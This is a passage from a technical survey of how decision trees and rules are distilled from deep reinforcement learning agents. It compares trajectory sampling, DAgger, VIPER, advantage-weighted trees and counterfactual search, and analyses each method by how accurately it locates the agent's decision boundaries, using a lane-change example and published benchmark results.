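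The action gap is a measure of a different kind. In *Low-Complexity Policy Tessellations*, Pokou defines a neighbourhood of the boundary as the set of states in which the action gap Δ(s) is at most some small number ε:

B(ε) = {s : Δ(s) ≤ ε}

If there are only two actions, a single wrong choice in one of these states loses at most ε, which is reassuring for someone who wants to replace the agent.

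This neighbourhood is less useful for finding the threshold, because its width depends on the scale of the values. In the lane-change example, suppose staying is worth 2t and changing lane is worth 6, where t is the time to collision. With ε = 2, the neighbourhood runs from 2 to 4 seconds. If the values were ten times smaller (0.2t and 0.6), the same ε would cover everything from 0 to 13 seconds. Every state recorded between 8 and 13 seconds would then count as near the boundary, but the recording would still contain nothing between 2 and 8 seconds. Policy churn is evidence of small action gaps, so it is not enough to establish whether recordings show where an agent's thresholds are.

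### When the objection holds

The network produces an action for any input, so a boundary among states the agent never visits is still part of the agent's policy. But its position there may have little to do with what the agent learned. In an inventory-control example from *Q-Measure-Learning for Continuous State RL* (2026), the policy that collected the data explored only one corner of the state space, and the estimated action values were accurate in that corner but unreliable elsewhere. A boundary calculated from the unreliable values could be almost anywhere.

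Whether an undetermined boundary matters depends on whether the agent could reach the states near it. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) distinguishes three kinds of state: those an agent meets when it follows its own policy, those it could reach by acting differently, and those it cannot reach. A time to collision of 4 seconds is easy to reach, since another driver only has to cut in a little further ahead. If the agent's action changes only in scenes where two cars occupy the same space, an investigator can safely leave that boundary out of the rules.

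The objection of Samadi and colleagues therefore holds when three things are true:

- The recording has a gap around some part of the boundary, and the gap is wider than the error that the investigator can accept, in the units that the rules use.
- The agent could meet states in that gap once it is in use, for example because traffic is denser than it was during the recording.
- The investigator wants to know when the agent changes its action, and does not just want a replacement that earns the same reward under the same conditions.

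Such gaps are more likely in a complex environment, because a boundary that depends on many quantities has more parts for the agent to miss. But simple environments can have them too, as the grid does. And an engineer may still find the threshold she needs in the recorded states of a complex environment, if the agent crosses it often and in small steps.

An investigator can often see the gap between recorded states without knowing where the true boundary is. In the lane-change example, the closest recorded states with different actions are at about 2 and 8 seconds. If the agent switches only once between them, the recording shows that it changes lane below some threshold between 2 and 8 seconds. The tree gives the threshold as 5 seconds and omits the range. To narrow the range, the investigator needs to know the agent's action in an unrecorded state. A single query at 5 seconds would cut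 the range in half.

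## Following the extracted rules and weighting costly mistakes

The best-known fixes for trajectory sampling query the agent in states that it never recorded. But researchers designed them to raise the return of the extracted rules, and any improvement in where the rules place the decision boundary is a by-product. One fix uses the rules to choose actions in the environment, then queries the agent for the action it would have taken in each state they reach. Another gives more weight to states in which a mistake would greatly reduce the return.

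### Small errors that add up

Once a surrogate takes over control, a single wrong action may lead to a state unlike any in the recording, where its next action is little better than a guess. Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, quote a bound that Ross and Bagnell derived for this problem in 2010. Suppose that an episode lasts T steps, that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that the surrogate chooses a wrong action in a share ε of the states the agent visits. Then

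J(surrogate) ≤ J(agent) + T²ε

where J is the expected total cost of an episode. At each of the T steps, the surrogate has a chance of about ε of making its first mistake. In the worst case it then pays the full cost in every remaining step, which can be nearly T of them.

For a 200-step episode and 99.9% fidelity on the agent's states, the bound allows an extra loss of up to 40 out of a possible 200. At 99% fidelity it guarantees nothing, because it allows 400, which is more than the surrogate could lose.

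Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published a remedy in 2011 under the name DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It works like this:

1. Run the teacher, record its states and actions, and fit a first student.
2. Run the student and record the states it visits.
3. Query the teacher for its action in each of these states.
4. Add the new pairs to the old ones, refit the student, and return to step 2.

Coppens and colleagues kept the agent in control during refinement, so they missed states that only the rules would lead to. DAgger collects those states.

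The bound now depends on the student's error rate in the states it visits itself. If the student is wrong in a share ε of them, and no single mistake adds more than u to the loss over the rest of the episode, its total loss is at most uTε. With u = 5 and the same 200 steps, an error rate of 0.1% gives a loss of at most 1, compared with 40 under the earlier bound. The improvement depends on whether the teacher could recover from the mistake. A car in the wrong lane can usually change back, but if one mistake can ruin the rest of the episode, u is close to T and the bound is roughly T²ε again.

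However, DAgger would not fix the lane-change rule from the previous section, where the agent switched at 3 seconds and the tree at 5. In light traffic the tree visits the same states as the agent, so every new label matches the tree's prediction and the threshold stays at 5.

### Weighting states by what a mistake costs

Li and colleagues use an exact formula for what a student loses, known as the performance-difference identity:

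return of student = return of teacher + Σ ρ(s) A(s, student(s))

The sum runs over all states. ρ(s) is the student's expected number of visits to s, with later visits discounted by γ. A(s, a) is the advantage of action a, defined as Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the teacher's expected return from s. If the teacher is deterministic, V(s) is the value of the action it chooses, so the advantage is zero and the state contributes nothing wherever the student chooses the same action. Where the student chooses a different action, it loses ρ(s) times the shortfall V(s) − Q(s, a).

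VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in 2018, uses the shortfall to decide which states deserve a tree's limited number of tests. It runs the DAgger loop with decision trees as students, and gives each state the weight

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where the minimum is over all actions. This is the most that one wrong action in s could cost. In each round, VIPER draws a training set from the accumulated states, with probabilities in proportion to their weights, and fits a tree to it. After the last round it keeps the tree that performs best. It was an early success for small trees: Engelhardt, Oedingen and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models*, report that it found a tree with a single test that earned a perfect return in a 200-step version of CartPole.

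The weights tend to make states near the decision boundary rare in the training data. In the lane-change example, staying was worth 2t and changing lane was worth 6, where t is the time to collision. A state at 9 seconds has a weight of 12, and a state at 3.1 seconds has a weight of 0.2. VIPER would therefore draw the 9-second state sixty times as often as the 3.1-second state, although only the 3.1-second state helps to locate the threshold.

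With more than two actions, a state at the boundary between two of them can have a high weight just because a third action is very bad. Suppose the car can also speed up, and that this has a value of −20 because it usually ends in a crash. The state at 3.1 seconds then has a weight of 26.2. Staying and changing lane still differ in value by only 0.2 there, but VIPER gives confusing them the same weight as speeding up into the car ahead.

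Li and colleagues removed this flaw by giving every action its own cost. Their tree minimises the total shortfall over the recorded states:

loss = Σ −A(s, tree(s))

Suppose one leaf of a tree contains five states at 2 seconds, where the agent changes lane, and one at 9 seconds, where it stays. An ordinary tree assigns the majority action, changing lane, to the whole leaf. But staying is 2 points worse in each of the five states, for a total of 10, while changing lane is 12 points worse in the sixth. Li and colleagues' tree therefore assigns staying, which differs from the agent's choice in five of the six states.

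Minimising only the shortfall works badly when the tree is small. With at most three nodes, a tree trained this way kept the CartPole pole up for 18 steps on average, compared with 176 for a tree trained only to imitate the agent's actions. The training states come from the agent's own episodes, and a small tree soon reaches states outside them. Li and colleagues therefore added a penalty α for every disagreement with the agent, regardless of the shortfall it causes.

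They tested trees of six sizes in CartPole, Mountain Car and Acrobot, in which a two-part arm must swing its tip up. Some version of their method earned the highest return in 15 of the 18 settings. This somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the researchers compared four versions of it with three alternatives and chose α based on the return. The version with the penalty and without VIPER's resampling beat plain imitation in 11 settings, tied in one and lost in six.

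A more telling test used the video game Pong, with trees limited to a size of 80. VIPER without its DAgger loop produced a tree with about the same fidelity as the tree of Li and colleagues, but it scored −7.6 on a scale from −21 to 21. The original network scored 21. Full VIPER performed about as well as the method of Li and colleagues, but its tree visited states less like the network's. The distance between the tree's distribution of states and the network's was 0.34 for VIPER and 0.09 for Li and colleagues.

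Li and colleagues see a drawback in aggregating data, because states that the teacher would never encounter can change the tree's structure. Their objection is fair if the tree is meant to describe how the agent normally plays. But the extra states may be the useful ones for locating a decision boundary, and a method that relies on a fixed recording leaves them out.

Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, also avoid querying the teacher during training. Their surrogate is a linear policy, which multiplies each quantity in the state by a weight for each action and converts the totals to probabilities. Training raises the average advantage and lowers the squared difference between the surrogate's action probabilities and the agent's. They derive this combination from a lower bound on the surrogate's return:

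return of surrogate − return of agent ≥ average advantage − γD²/(2(1 − γ)³)

D is the largest difference between the two policies in any state, and the bound assumes rewards of at most 1. The second term is very large for ordinary values of γ. At γ = 0.99 and D = 0.1, it is 4,950, although no policy can earn more than 100. The bound gives a reason for including both terms, but it is too loose to be a practical guarantee. The researchers set the balance between the terms by hand.

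Dispoto and colleagues mainly tested their method on a pole-balancing task with 100 actions. The force on the cart follows a sine curve over two full cycles of the action number, so most forces occur about four times under different numbers. Imitating the action numbers makes the surrogate reproduce distinctions that have no effect. Adding the advantage gave a higher average return with less variation between runs. In a version of Mountain Car with 50 actions, where small errors do little harm, imitation alone was enough. They plot the returns but report no fidelity score. They acknowledge that the method trades close imitation for simplicity where the agent's choice makes little difference to the return. For an agent with accurate values, this includes the states around its decision boundaries.

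### Clustering and perturbing the visited states

*ORCAID* combines a DAgger loop with the states it generates by adding noise to the centres of clusters of visited states. The clusters serve to even out the recording. Each centre is equally likely to supply a new state, so a region that the agent visited ten thousand times counts for no more than one it visited ten times. The full procedure then continues as follows:

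1. Query the agent for its action in each generated state.
2. Fit a tree whose tests combine several quantities, with a linear formula for the action in each leaf.
3. Run the tree and keep the states where its action differs strongly from the agent's.
4. Cluster and perturb these states, query the agent again, and refit.

The loop ends when the return falls or no strong disagreements between the tree and the agent remain. A disagreement is strong if the squared difference between their actions exceeds half the range of the action. For a single action between −1 and 1, the two must differ by more than 1 for the state to be added to the new data.

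The noise could help to locate a boundary by chance. *ORCAID* scales each quantity from 0 to 1, and in five of nine tasks the noise had a standard deviation of 0.15. If the time to collision runs from 0 to 15 seconds, this is 2.25 seconds. About a quarter of the states generated from a centre at 1 second would then fall between 2 and 4 seconds, where the lane-changing agent has its threshold. The standard deviation was only 0.02 in Hopper, a one-legged robot, and 0.01 in Half Cheetah, a running robot with 17 quantities in its state. The noise is therefore least likely to locate a boundary in complex environments, which are the ones Samadi and colleagues had in mind.

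The actions are continuous, so *ORCAID* measures fidelity as the mean squared difference between the surrogate's action and the agent's. The table gives this error in thousandths and the surrogate's return as a percentage of the agent's. Errors are comparable only within a row. The ordinary decision trees also went through a DAgger loop.

| Task | *ORCAID* return | *ORCAID* error | Decision tree return | Decision tree error |
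|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 98% | 17 | 99% | 20 |
| Pendulum | 92% | 24 | 93% | 37 |
| Lunar Lander | 90% | 71 | 39% | 102 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 84% | 15 | 85% | 7 |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | 103% | 12 | 5% | 42 |
| Reacher | 80% | 3 | 56% | 7 |
| Swimmer | 90% | 59 | 95% | 58 |
| Hopper | 89% | 51 | 17% | 56 |
| Half Cheetah | 78% | 51 | 47% | 72 |

In several rows, lower error does not go with higher return. In Hopper the two surrogates have nearly the same error, but one earns 89% of the agent's return and the other 17%. A third method, RuleFit, has a much larger error of 77 in Hopper but still earns 85%. In Inverted Pendulum the decision tree imitates the agent twice as closely as *ORCAID* by this measure but earns no more return.

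*ORCAID* was also tested without the DAgger loop on two tasks. In Swimmer, removing the loop reduced the return of a tree with two levels of tests from 90% to 72%. In Pendulum, it made no difference to the return at any of the four depths.

### Episodes, a box or the tree's own states

Engelhardt and colleagues compared three ways of collecting 30,000 training states for the same kind of tree:

- *Episodes* uses only states that the trained agent visits.
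- *Box* draws states uniformly from a box around the visited ones and queries the agent there. On each side, the box extends beyond the most extreme recorded value by 1.5 times the interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the recorded values. It stops at the limits of the environment.
- *Iterative* begins with 20,000 states from the agent's episodes. In each of ten rounds, it picks the best tree so far, takes 1,000 random states from that tree's own episodes, and labels them with the agent's actions.

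The third method is close to DAgger. Keeping only the states where the tree and the agent disagree, as Coppens and colleagues did in their refinement, made no noticeable difference.

The researchers tried tree depths from 1 to 10 in seven environments and counted an environment as solved if the tree's average return over 100 episodes reached a threshold. They set the thresholds for CartPole SwingUp and Pendulum themselves. The table gives the smallest depth at which an oblique tree solved each environment. Each test in an oblique tree compares a weighted sum of all the quantities with a threshold.

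| Environment | Return needed | Episodes | Box | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −100 | 1 | none | 1 |
| CartPole | 475 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| CartPole SwingUp | 840 | none | none | 7 |
| Lunar Lander | 200 | none | 2 | 2 |
| Mountain Car | −110 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Mountain Car, continuous actions | 90 | 1 | 1 (unstable) | 1 |
| Pendulum | −170 | 9 | 6 | 5 |

Iterative training was the only method that solved all seven, and no other method solved any of them with a shallower tree. But it took about ten times as long as using episodes alone, mainly because every new tree has to run in the environment.

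The advantage of iterative training nearly disappears for ordinary if-then rules, which test one quantity at a time. With these rules, iterative training solved Pendulum at depth 7, while training on episodes failed at every depth up to 10. In the other six environments, the two methods needed the same depth or both failed. Following the surrogate gave better data, but the better data mostly did not help these axis-parallel trees.

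Box sampling did well in Lunar Lander, where the agent's own episodes were not enough. One of its two weaknesses is that many points in a box may be impossible states. Pendulum, for example, describes an angle by its cosine and sine, whose squares must add up to 1, and a random pair of numbers almost never satisfies this. The researchers fixed this in Pendulum by sampling the angle itself, but they could not rule out less obvious constraints elsewhere.

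Impossible states may also have caused the failure in Acrobot, whose state contains the cosine and sine of each of two angles. Each cosine-sine pair must lie on the unit circle. If the box ignores this constraint, fewer than one point in 40 comes within 0.05 of the circle for both angles. This explanation is a guess based on how the state is built.

The failure at low tree depths in Mountain Car has a clearer cause. Engelhardt and colleagues plotted the network's action for every position and velocity, and found a needlessly complicated map. In one large area of it, the network accelerates to the right when the car is far to the right and moving left at high speed. The agent never enters this area, and hardly could, because an episode ends when the car reaches the top of the right-hand slope, before it can speed back down. Box sampling includes this area, so a shallow tree uses some of its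 few tests on it.

Engelhardt and colleagues say the tree then learns partly "wrong" actions, and the quotation marks are theirs. The actions are wrong for driving out of the valley, but the network would choose them. A tree that reproduces them represents the whole network more faithfully but drives the car worse. Box sampling cannot distinguish areas the agent can't reach from areas it hasn't visited yet.

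### Why a good return can hide a misplaced boundary

All these methods judge the surrogate at least partly by its return. The performance-difference identity shows why return is a weak test of where the surrogate's decision boundary lies. Suppose an agent always chooses the action with the highest value, and its values are accurate and vary continuously with the state. The action gap then shrinks to zero at the boundary between two actions, so rules that choose the wrong one only near the boundary lose almost no return.

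In the lane-change example, the rule with the 5-second threshold is wrong between 3 and 5 seconds, where the shortfall is 2t − 6. The shortfall rises from 0 at the true boundary to 4 at the false one and averages 2. Suppose slightly denser traffic puts one discounted visit in 200 in this range, spread evenly. With γ = 0.9, the discounted visits add up to 10, so the total loss is 10 × 1/200 × 2 = 0.1. For comparison, a single state at 9 seconds has a value of 18.

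Moving the threshold to 4 seconds halves both the number of wrong states and the average loss in each, so the overall loss falls to 0.025. Near the true boundary, the loss is proportional to the square of the threshold's distance from it. Trees with thresholds within about a second of the boundary therefore have nearly the same return, and random variation between episodes can easily outweigh the difference when someone picks the tree with the best return.

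Mountain Car provides a real case. One of the trees that Engelhardt and colleagues obtained by iterative training has a single test:

IF 0.3072 × position − 34.55 × velocity ≤ −0.1461 THEN push right, ELSE push left.

This amounts to pushing roughly in the direction the car is already moving. The network has 134,656 weights, and its map of actions is irregular, with patches where it does not push at all, which the tree never does. Yet from the same starting positions, a tree with one test averaged −104.1 and the network −101.2, a difference of about three time steps. In the version with continuous actions, the one-test tree did slightly better than the network.

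A small shortfall can still add up to a large loss if it occurs at nearly every step. Engelhardt and colleagues varied the numbers in a one-test tree for CartPole and found that the return was most sensitive to the threshold, dropping quickly when they moved it in either direction. The balancing cart spends nearly all its time close to that boundary, so moving the threshold changes the action in a large share of the states it reaches. A good return is therefore decent evidence for the parts of a boundary that the agent often crosses when following the rules, but poor evidence for the parts it seldom comes near.

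The argument also depends on accurate values, which is a demanding condition because an agent that always takes the best action according to the exact values of its own policy is already optimal. Real networks only estimate these values. If each estimate is off by at most δ, the shortfall at the agent's boundary can be as large as 2δ.

Suppose the network overestimates the value of staying by 4. The agent then changes lane only below 1 second, because 2t + 4 equals 6 at t = 1. At 1.1 seconds it stays, although staying is worth only 2.2 and changing lane is worth 6. A rule that changes lane there disagrees with the agent and gains 3.8. Mistakes of this kind can explain why a surrogate sometimes outperforms its teacher. VIPER would give this state little weight, because it computes its weights from the same faulty estimates, which put the two actions only 0.2 apart.

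The argument also doesn't cover agents whose policy does not come from values. PPO, for example, adjusts the action probabilities directly. Its boundary lies where two actions are equally probable, but they may not be equally good there. To apply their method to such agents, Li and colleagues assumed that the action probabilities are a softmax of the action values. Under this assumption, the advantage of an action is the logarithm of its probability. Two equally probable actions then have the same advantage, so the method gives no weight to confusing them, even if one of them leads to a crash.

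They used this version for a PPO agent in a driving simulator. The tree with the penalty for disagreements earned 16.0 on average, against 15.4 for plain imitation and 16.6 for the network. The spread was about 7 in each case, so the difference is hard to interpret. An investigator with a simulator can avoid the assumption by starting the agent in a state near its decision boundary, forcing each of the two actions once, letting the agent continue on its own, and comparing the average returns.

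## Generating boundary states with counterfactual search

An investigator doesn't have to wait for an agent to come near its decision boundary. She can start from a state that the agent visited and search for a counterfactual state just across the boundary. Samadi and colleagues extracted their highway rules from such states:

1. Train the agent, or teacher, on images of the road.
2. Train a small student network to imitate the teacher, using the vehicles' positions and speeds instead of images.
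3. Take a state, choose a different action, and search for the nearest state in which the student takes that action.
4. Redraw this state as images and check that the teacher takes the new action too.
5. Convert the positions and speeds to times to collision.
6. Fit a decision tree to the times to collision and the actions.

The student, which has about 72,000 parameters, spares them a search over the teacher's images, with its invisible noise.

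The researchers tested three kinds of teacher: DQN, which is value-based, and PPO and A2C, which adjust action probabilities directly. Each student learned from its teacher's action scores. One of the three training losses divides these scores by a number τ, then converts them to probabilities with a softmax. With the τ of 0.01 used for DQN, if two action values differ by only 0.05, the better action gets 99.3% of the probability, so the student learns little except which action is best. That should suit a search for the places where the best action changes.

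With this loss, the students earned between 86% and 109% of their teachers' rewards on a highway, at a roundabout and in Pong.

### How far the search moves

The search uses a loss that Wachter and colleagues had proposed for simpler models, such as those that score credit applications:

L(σ′) = λ (M(σ′) − a′)² + dist(σ, σ′)

Here σ is the original state, σ′ is the altered one, M(σ′) is the student's output and a′ is the output the investigator wants. The first term falls as M(σ′) approaches a′. The second is the Euclidean distance between σ and σ′. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms.

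Suppose the search starts at a time to collision of 4 seconds, where the student stays in its lane. The student's score for changing lane rises linearly from 0 at 4 seconds to 1 at 2 seconds, and it changes lane once the score passes 0.5, at 3 seconds. Reducing the time to collision by x seconds adds x to the distance term and lowers the first term to λ(1 − x/2)². For λ above 1, the total is smallest at x = 2 − 2/λ.

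With λ = 1.5, the search stops at 3.33 seconds, short of the boundary at 3 seconds. With λ = 2 it stops on the boundary, and with λ = 4 it continues past it to 2.5 seconds. Raising λ further moves the result towards 2 seconds, one second past the boundary. The search therefore produces a counterfactual state near the boundary only if λ is well chosen.

Samadi and colleagues describe raising λ as part of the search, but they report results for fixed values of 0.99, 0.5 and 0.1. These values can't be compared with those in the example because the units differ. For PPO on the highway, lowering λ from 0.99 to 0.1 reduced the mean change, measured in the redrawn images, from 1.369 to 0.316. The share of states that passed the teacher check also fell, from 97.38% to 22.25%, so the setting with the smallest changes failed most often to switch the action.

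The search can fail because it stops before it reaches the student's boundary, or because it crosses the student's boundary without crossing the teacher's. The published figures don't separate these two causes.

### How many states pass the check

Validity is the share of generated states that pass the check in step 4, which requires the teacher to choose a different action than it did in the original state and the student to choose that same new action. The table compares validity at λ = 0.99 with that of two earlier methods, by Olson and colleagues and by Huber and colleagues, that generate altered images directly.

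| Task | Agent | Samadi and colleagues | Olson and colleagues | Huber and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | A2C | 97.38% | 88.38% | 78.05% |
| Highway | DQN | 87.38% | 99.82% | 73.88% |
| Highway | PPO | 97.38% | 80.59% | 75.19% |
| Roundabout | A2C | 68.00% | did not converge | 28.08% |
| Roundabout | DQN | 60.63% | did not converge | 81.65% |
| Roundabout | PPO | 86.75% | did not converge | 73.14% |
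| Pong | A2C | 76.00% | 95.64% | 67.87% |
| Pong | DQN | 89.27% | 91.81% | 66.25% |
| Pong | PPO | 91.77% | 71.28% | 85.04% |

The student-based search had the highest validity in five of the nine settings. Its clearer advantage is that its images look like scenes from the environment, while some images from the other two methods showed cars beside the road or a Pong player with two paddles. On the highway, the student-based search changed less than 2% of the pixels, and the other methods changed between 59% and 99%.

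At the roundabout, nearly two in five of the states generated for DQN failed. The student earned at least 89% of the teacher's reward there under every training loss, so the problem was hard to detect from reward alone.

### Two rules that contradict each other

Samadi and colleagues print two rules for the PPO agent on the highway. The numbers are times to collision in seconds:

- Rule 1: IF left < 7.34 AND forward < 5.96 AND right < 9.64 THEN change to the right lane
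- Rule 2: IF left < 10.48 AND forward < 4.23 AND right < 3.5 THEN change to the left lane

A scene with 5 seconds on the left, 4 seconds ahead and 3 seconds on the right satisfies both rules, so the agent should move right under rule 1 and left under rule 2. The same conflict arises in every scene with less than 7.34 seconds on the left, 4.23 ahead and 3.5 on the right. These are crowded scenes, where the car's direction matters a good deal.

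A single decision tree cannot produce this conflict, because each state follows only one path and the paths to any two leaves take opposite branches of at least one test. The printed rules contain only upper limits, so if they come from one tree, at least one lower limit is missing.

The missing condition might be that rule 1 requires at least 3.5 seconds on the right, or that it requires at least 4.23 seconds ahead. Either condition would remove the overlap, but the resulting rules would describe different agents. With 5 seconds on the left, 4 ahead and 6 on the right, the car goes right under the first version, while neither rule applies under the second. An ordered list would also resolve the conflict, but the researchers don't give an order.

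Rule 1 is odd even on its own, because it sends the car into the right lane when a collision there is half a second away, although the reward penalises collisions. This is another sign that a lower limit is missing. The researchers acknowledge "a considerable level of simplification" in the rules, but a reader can't tell which conditions they left out.

They do not report the rules' fidelity or compare them with rules fitted to recorded trajectories. Their objection to the rule mining of Coppens and colleagues may well be right, but the experiment does not test whether counterfactual states lead to better rules.

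### A state can pass the check far from the agent's boundary

The search finds the boundary of the student, which learned from a limited set of states scored by the teacher. If those states leave a region uncovered, the student's boundary there is as arbitrary as a decision tree's.

Suppose the teacher changes lane below 3 seconds, but the training states are all below 2 or above 8 seconds, and the student happens to switch at 5. A search that starts at 9 seconds stops at, say, 4.9, where the student changes lane and the teacher stays, so the state fails the check. A search that starts at 1 second stops at 5.1, where both networks stay, so the state passes even though it is 2.1 seconds from the teacher's boundary.

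The validity check shows only that the teacher's action changes somewhere between the original state and the altered one, so high validity does not establish that the altered state is close to the boundary. Samadi and colleagues describe counterfactuals as "naturally near the decision boundary", but they did not measure how far their states were from the teacher's boundary.

The failed state at 4.9 seconds is also useful, because it shows that the teacher stays there. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) describes how to use such information to correct an image classifier. A teacher, who may be a person, judges whether each counterfactual changed the feature that should decide the answer, and the image then enters the training data with the appropriate label. In the lane example, adding 4.9 seconds with the label "stay" would put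 a tree's threshold at 3.45, halfway between 2 and 4.9. Retraining the student and searching again could bring the threshold still closer to the teacher's.

Another option is to omit the low-dimensional student. *SAFE-RL* (Samadi, Koufos and colleagues, 2024) used a saliency map, which marks the pixels that most influence the agent's action, to guide a network that generates altered images. This method suits environments that provide images but no list of positions and speeds, though an investigator who wants rules about times to collision would still have to extract those quantities from the images.

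### Crossings that the search misses

Counterfactual search can recover information that a recording lacks. Suppose an agent on the 20-by-20 grid goes right along the bottom row and then up the last column. The recording doesn't include what it would do in the other 361 cells. If the investigator starts a search in each visited cell of the last column and queries the agent directly, she finds that it goes right in the neighbouring cell to the left. This gives her 18 unvisited boundary cells, so she can see the boundary in every row that the search covers.

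But each search stops at the nearest decision boundary. Suppose the lane-changing agent, which changes lane below 3 seconds, also has a quirk of changing lane between 5 and 6 seconds. Searches that start above 8 seconds find the boundary at 6, and searches that start below 2 seconds find the one at 3. Repeating these searches never finds the boundary at 5.

Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, analyse how much of a boundary such searches recover. They study classifiers with two answers, such as accepting or rejecting a loan. Divide the input space into small cells and suppose that the boundary passes through k of them, in a straight piece each time. If n searches start from random points and each finds the exact nearest crossing, then

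P(a counterfactual in every boundary cell) ≥ 1 − k(1 − v)ⁿ

Here v is the chance that a random starting point leads to the hardest-to-reach boundary cell. With 100 cells, v = 0.01 and 1,000 searches, the probability of reaching every cell is at least 99.6%.

Their starting points are spread uniformly. If searches start from visited states instead, v must be the chance that a search from a visited state reaches the hardest piece. If no such search can reach it, v is zero and running more searches does not help.

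The expected error also depends on the number of input quantities, d. For a smooth boundary that encloses a convex region, Dissanayake and Dutta show that the expected error shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/(d−1)), where n is the number of searches. By this formula, halving the error takes twice as many searches with three quantities and about 2,900 times as many with 24. The error fell faster than this in their experiments, so the formula somewhat overestimates the number of searches needed.

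The formula also assumes that the surrogate uses the direction of each search. The line from a starting point to its exact nearest crossing meets a smooth boundary at a right angle, so one crossing gives both the boundary's position and its slope at that point. A decision tree fitted to states and actions does not use the slope, so it may need many more counterfactual states than the theory suggests, especially if the boundary is diagonal.

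### Unreachable and adversarial states

A counterfactual state may be one that the agent can never encounter. Samadi and colleagues move vehicles and let the environment draw the images, which avoids half-drawn cars. They argue that this guarantees plausible states, but the published loss contains only the student's output and the distance, and neither term prevents two cars from overlapping.

*RACCER* (2023) replaces geometric distance with the number of actions needed to get from one state to the other. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that this method needs access to the agent's environment because it explores the states that can follow the original one. RACCER also favours paths that the agent's policy is likely to take. In two small grid environments, its counterfactuals were easier to reach than those of the comparison methods.

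The preference for likely paths makes it harder to find unfamiliar parts of the boundary. For example, an agent in light traffic could reduce the time to collision to 4 seconds by accelerating towards the car ahead. If the agent never does this on its own, the search penalizes that state, even though another driver could easily create it by cutting in.

A generated state may also fall in a small pocket where the model behaves strangely. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example without crossing the decision boundary. A counterfactual in a pocket with no correctly classified training example is therefore unjustified.

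They sampled points around test examples from four datasets, out to the nearest correctly classified training example of another class. Depending on the dataset and classifier, between 29% and 81% of the test examples had unjustified counterfactuals nearby. They then ran three search methods on the examples where at least a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. Between 63% and 100% of the counterfactuals they found were justified.

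For an agent, visited states could serve as the training examples. The strip between 5 and 6 seconds would then be unjustified, because the agent never visited it and a path from it to the states below 2 seconds would cross a boundary. A state at 2.9 seconds would be justified, even though the agent never visited it either.

An investigator who wants to describe the agent should still keep unjustified states that can occur in traffic. For example, this agent will change lane if a car cuts in 5.5 seconds ahead.

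A related problem is adversarial states, where tiny changes to the input flip a network's answer for no reason a person could recognise. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) tests for them by distilling a second model from the first, with different random starting weights, and counting how often the counterfactual flips the second model too. The teacher check works in a similar way, since a state that depends on a flaw in the student alone will usually fail to change the teacher's action. Connectedness is less useful here, as ongoing experiments mentioned by Laugel and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples can count as justified.

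### Correct counterfactuals can shift the boundary

Counterfactual states can mislead a rule learner if they all lie on one side of the boundary, even when they are close to it and correctly labeled. In light traffic, the agent's recorded states are below 2 or above 8 seconds, and a tree puts the threshold at 5. Suppose the investigator starts searches only from the common states above 8 seconds, and each ends at 2.9 seconds, where the agent changes lane. Once she adds these states to the recording, it contains lane changes up to 2.9 seconds and the other action only above 8. The tree therefore moves the threshold to 5.45, further from the true value of 3.

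Leaving out the recorded states causes a different problem. A counterfactual state always has a different action from the state where the search began. If an agent speeds up in 95 of 100 starting states, and the investigator runs one search from each, at most 5 of the counterfactuals can be labeled "speed up". A tree fitted to them may learn to tell left from right, but they contain little evidence of where speeding up ends. Samadi and colleagues fitted their tree to counterfactual states but don't say how many had each action.

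Neural surrogates have the same trouble with one-sided data, because training tends to keep the boundary away from the examples. Dissanayake and Dutta propose counterfactual clamping to fix this. Ordinary training pushes the surrogate's probability for a counterfactual's class towards 1, while clamping only requires it to reach 0.5. At a probability of 0.6, the ordinary loss is 0.51, so training keeps raising the probability, but the clamping loss is zero. At 0.4, the ordinary loss is 0.92 and the clamping loss is 0.02.

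They compared the two losses on four datasets, using 400 queries and counterfactuals from one side only. The table gives the average fidelity of surrogates with the same architecture as the original model, both on held-out data and on points spread uniformly over the input space.

| What the model predicts | Held-out, ordinary | Held-out, clamped | Uniform, ordinary | Uniform, clamped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
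| Income | 91% | 94% | 84% | 91% |
| Reoffending | 92% | 96% | 94% | 96% |
| Credit card default | 89% | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Home loan risk | 91% | 96% | 92% | 94% |

Clamping helped in every case, but it needs a surrogate that outputs a probability and learns by gradually adjusting its parameters, so a standard decision tree learner cannot use it directly.

*DualCF* (2022) searches for the counterfactual of each counterfactual, a remedy that works with any learner. In the lane example, a second search from 2.9 seconds back towards staying would end at about 3.1 seconds, so the tree would put its threshold at 3.0.

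Dissanayake and Dutta tested this remedy too. On the home loan data with 100 queries, ordinary training on counterfactuals from both sides reached 94% fidelity on held-out data. Adding the second counterfactuals raised it to 97%, and clamping with the same data reached 98%. Clamping with counterfactuals from one side reached 90%. The second search also adds training examples, so the shift in the boundary may not explain the whole gain. With a different surrogate architecture and 200 queries, the second counterfactuals lowered fidelity from 95% to 92%.

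The same experiments show a drawback of making counterfactuals more realistic. C-CHVAE, which uses a generative network to keep counterfactuals close to real data, often produced ones well past the boundary. With 100 queries, surrogates trained on these counterfactuals reached 77% fidelity with ordinary training and 80% with clamping, compared with 91% and 95% for the nearest counterfactuals. Using the nearest real example with the other answer gave 93% and 95%.

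### Training on pairs from both sides

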